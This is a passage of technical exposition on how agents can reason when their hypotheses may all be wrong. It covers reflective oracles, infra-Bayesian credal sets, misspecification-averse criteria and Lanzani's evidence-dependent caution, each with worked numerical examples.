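A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids the paradox by answering at random when necessary. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The probability is then neither above nor below one half, so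 either answer is acceptable.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle to construct a set of environments that includes ones containing other Bayesian agents with priors over the same set. Each agent then gives the true environment a positive probability. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate them, but it cannot determine when its approximation is good enough. A real agent with a fixed amount of computation still faces the problem that its prior may exclude the truth.

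### Why "none of these" has no likelihood

As noted in the first section, a catch-all hypothesis such as "none of these" usually has no likelihood. To compute one, the agent would have to list and weigh the hypotheses it had failed to think of.

An agent can add a specific hypothesis to stand in for the ones it is missing. Suppose its hypotheses about a fair coin are that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.7, and it adds a catch-all, "some other chance of heads, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1". After 100 evenly split tosses, the catch-all and the 0.4 hypothesis have about the same likelihood. After 1,000, the catch-all's likelihood is about 29 million times higher. But the catch-all still assumes independent tosses, so it gives a strictly alternating sequence the same likelihood as any other sequence of the same length with as many heads.

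The agent can instead measure its model's fit without giving "none of these" a probability. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses the log-likelihood ratio

$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{\text{likelihood of the best distribution in a wider set}}{\text{likelihood of the best hypothesis in the model}}.$$

Suppose the only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.9, and 600 of 1,000 tosses land heads. The better hypothesis is 0.4, but the probability that best fits the data is 0.6, and the natural log of the likelihood ratio between 0.6 and 0.4 is 81. If the true probability were 0.4, the log ratio between the best-fitting probability and 0.4 would exceed 2 in only about 5% of samples.

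When outcomes are continuous, the wider set can't include every distribution. A distribution that put all its probability on the observed values would fit infinitely better than any smooth hypothesis, so the ratio would always be infinite. The analyst must therefore decide again what kinds of hypothesis might be missing. Lanzani also assumes that each outcome depends only on the current action. If the model contains the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.5, the alternating coin gives a ratio of zero after every even number of tosses.

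### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alexander Appel. In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes it as a way to analyse reinforcement learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

A motivating example is a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. A Bayesian who assumes independent tosses and has a flat prior on the chance of heads forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. After the run of 1,024 heads, this forecast is 0.67. The next 2,048 tosses are all tails, but the forecast stays above one half for the first 683 of them. More data never fixes this, because the share of heads keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

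Someone who knows the pattern can exploit these forecasts. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that pays 1 on heads and costs 1.5 on tails, but only during a run of tails. The Bayesian accepts whenever its forecast for heads is above 0.6, so it accepts the first 228 bets in that run and loses 342.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions instead of a single one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses a *credal set*, a closed set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members. The agent takes the action whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. If the set allows every probability of heads from 0 to 1, the bookmaker's bet has a lowest expected reward of −1.5, so the agent refuses it and loses nothing.

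This rule also fits a common human reaction that no single prior explains. Many people would pay less to bet on a colour drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and one other colour than from an urn known to be half red, whichever colour they bet on. If a person's credal set lets the chance of red be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, then under the rule a bet that wins 100 is worth at most 30 to them on either colour.

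A hypothesis can thus describe one regularity, such as "every second toss is heads", and leave everything else open. In one class of problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis predicts the result of only one recommended action in each situation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that hypotheses also differ from plain credal sets because each element carries a constant offset. When the agent updates, the offset tracks the reward the agent would have received had events gone differently, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

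### What the guarantees require

The agent can have several such hypotheses and learn which one is true. In the simplest case, where the agent faces the same choice every round, a good method is to take the action with the best average reward so far and try the others less and less often. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that some action earns at least 3 per round on average. If the average reward of the agent's current choice falls below 3, the agent eventually switches, so in the long run it earns at least about 3 per round.

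This guarantee has limits. The agent might have been able to earn 10, but *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that regret in this setting is measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier standard. The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is true. An agent can ensure this by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the payoff of the safest action. The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes, since it has to try actions to learn about them.

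Critics object that an agent can meet the guarantee and still behave foolishly. Suppose the agent loses 3 points for each day of bad weather and 1 point each time it touches a hot stove. It touches the stove every day as long as the weather so far has strictly alternated between good and bad, and otherwise never touches it. Each of its hypotheses gives only a range for the daily chance of bad weather. If the top of the range is below 1, strict alternation almost surely ends soon, and the agent stops touching the stove. If the top is 1, the worst case is bad weather every day, a daily loss of 3, while alternating weather plus the stove averages a loss of only 2.5. The rule therefore has almost no regret under any of the hypotheses, but the agent burns its hand every day if the weather does alternate.

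Adding hypotheses that describe only part of a pattern helps. Suppose bad weather falls exactly on days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, about 61% of days, and the agent touches the stove as long as the weather follows this pattern. A hypothesis on which days divisible by 4 or 9 are good, with the other days left open, is enough to rule out this behaviour. Under that hypothesis, the average loss from weather alone is at most 2 a day, while the loss from this pattern plus the stove is about 2.8, so the agent's regret would be large. There are still other patterns that no hypothesis on the list describes well enough.

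Critics also worry that these rules make agents too pessimistic. If a hypothesis leaves open whether a meteor will strike tomorrow, the agent may act today as if it will. Defenders reply that if the strike is a separate hypothesis, under which nothing the agent does matters, it doesn't affect the agent's choices. But this doesn't help when a single hypothesis allows both a strike and ordinary life.

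### A price on departing from the model

Economists have developed a less extreme form of caution. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a decision maker who has a set $Q$ of hypotheses based on theory or evidence and fears that all of them are false. In its most tractable form, their criterion values an action $a$ with payoff $u(a)$ at

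$$V(a)=\min_p\Big\{E_p[u(a)]+\frac1\Lambda\,\min_{q\in Q}D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

One can think of an opponent who picks the distribution $p$ to hurt the decision maker but pays a price for moving away from $Q$. The number $\Lambda$ measures the fear of misspecification, and a higher value makes departures cheaper. In a 2020 version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the calculation needs only the hypotheses themselves:

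$$V(a)=\min_{q\in Q}\,-\frac1\Lambda\log E_q\big[e^{-\Lambda u(a)}\big].$$

In the earlier disaster example, acting gives a reward of 1 on an ordinary day and −500 in a disaster. Suppose the agent has only hypothesis A, under which the chance of disaster is 0.1%, but the true chance is 1%.

| Fear $\Lambda$ | Value of acting | Chance of disaster under the opponent's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.1% |
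| 0.001 | +0.35 | 0.16% |
| 0.0025 | 0 | 0.35% |
| 0.01 | −12.9 | 13% |

When $\Lambda$ is above about 0.0025, the agent doesn't act and so avoids an average loss of 4 a day, even though the true distribution is not in its model. If A were true, the agent would miss out on a gain of 0.5 a day by not acting.

As $\Lambda$ approaches zero, the criterion becomes the plain worst case over $Q$. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision maker who uses that rule neutral towards misspecification, meaning one who is cautious about which hypothesis is right but doesn't worry that all may be wrong. Such a decision maker would refuse to act with hypotheses A and B on the list, because B gives the right chance of disaster, but would act with A alone.

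The protection doesn't cover events that the model rules out. If A assigned disaster zero probability, any distribution that gave it positive probability would be infinitely far from A in KL divergence, so acting would be worth 1 whatever the value of $\Lambda$.

### Caution that depends on the evidence

A fixed $\Lambda$ makes an agent too timid if its model is right and perhaps too bold if it is badly wrong. Lanzani's agent adjusts $\Lambda$ as it learns. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, values each action under each hypothesis with the criterion above, and averages the values by posterior probability. After $t$ rounds it sets

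$$\Lambda=\frac{\text{LLR}}{c\,t},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The concern is therefore proportional to the model's average misfit per observation. If the model contains the truth, the misfit goes to zero and the agent ends up choosing as an ordinary Bayesian would.

In Lanzani's main example, the agent considers two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.6. The agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. An ordinary Bayesian settles on 0.4, bets on tails, and loses 0.2 a round on average. For Lanzani's agent, the average misfit approaches 0.081. Betting on tails has negative value once $\Lambda$ exceeds 0.405, so if $c$ is below 0.2 the agent eventually stays out. It then loses nothing, but it never discovers that betting on heads would earn 0.2 a round on average.

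Lanzani proves that for each decision problem some $c$ gives the agent two guarantees. Its long-run average payoff is at least about what the safest action guarantees. If the model is nearly right and the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does, the agent also earns about as much as the best action would. In some problems, a rule cannot achieve both if its concern always grows much faster or much slower than the average misfit. The right $c$ depends on the problem, so the agent's designer has to choose it. Lanzani adds that the result holds under a weaker condition when the wider comparison set also leaves out the truth.

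If the model is false and the agent's behaviour settles, the long-run action depends on how strongly the agent reacts to misfit.

| Concern relative to the average misfit | Long-run action |
|---|---|
| Becomes negligible | Best under the closest hypotheses, a Berk–Nash equilibrium |
| Stays proportional | Best under the closest hypotheses after hedging in proportion to their misfit |
| Grows without limit | Best in the worst case that the model doesn't rule out |

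An agent's behaviour may not settle on one policy. Lanzani gives the example of a central bank whose model leaves out the effect of an aggressive policy on how much inflation varies, which is to increase it. The model fits the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that the model is wrong and eventually tries the aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, so the bank's concern rises and it returns to the conservative policy. Over time the bank becomes nearly indifferent between the two policies, so it has little reason to break the cycle.

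### When caution helps and when it hurts

Caution can correct a mistake that makes an agent too bold. For example, the earlier worker who assumed a single tax rate for all income worked too hard. Suppose this worker can earn 1 or 2, taxed at average rates of 25% and 50%, and earning 2 takes effort worth 0.4. Earning 1 is better, because it is worth 0.75 and earning 2 is worth 0.6. But a worker who earns 2 learns a rate of 50%, concludes that earning 1 would be worth only 0.5, and keeps earning 2. In Lanzani's version, the worker also assumes that tax bills have twice their real variance, so the model misfits by about 0.097 per observation. Uncertainty about the tax rate matters more at the higher income, so the worker switches to earning 1 and stays there if $c$ is below about 0.8.

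The correction depends on the second mistake, the wrong variance. If the worker assumed the right variance, a flat rate of 50% would exactly match the tax bills at an income of 2, so the concern would fall to zero and the worker would keep earning 2.

Caution can also strengthen a bias. Lanzani considers a buyer who doesn't realize that sellers ask more for better goods. The buyer bids too little because they overlook that higher bids would bring in better goods. The data contradict the buyer's model, which makes the buyer more cautious, and a bid of zero is the safest choice. If the bias alone drives the buyer out of the market, added caution keeps the buyer out.

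These rules assume that the agent knows what each outcome is worth, which an agent that infers a person's reward function doesn't. When the earlier agent that scored only speed saw only choices in which the faster option was less safe, its model had no misfit. Lanzani's rule would therefore give it no reason for caution, although its inferred reward was wrong.
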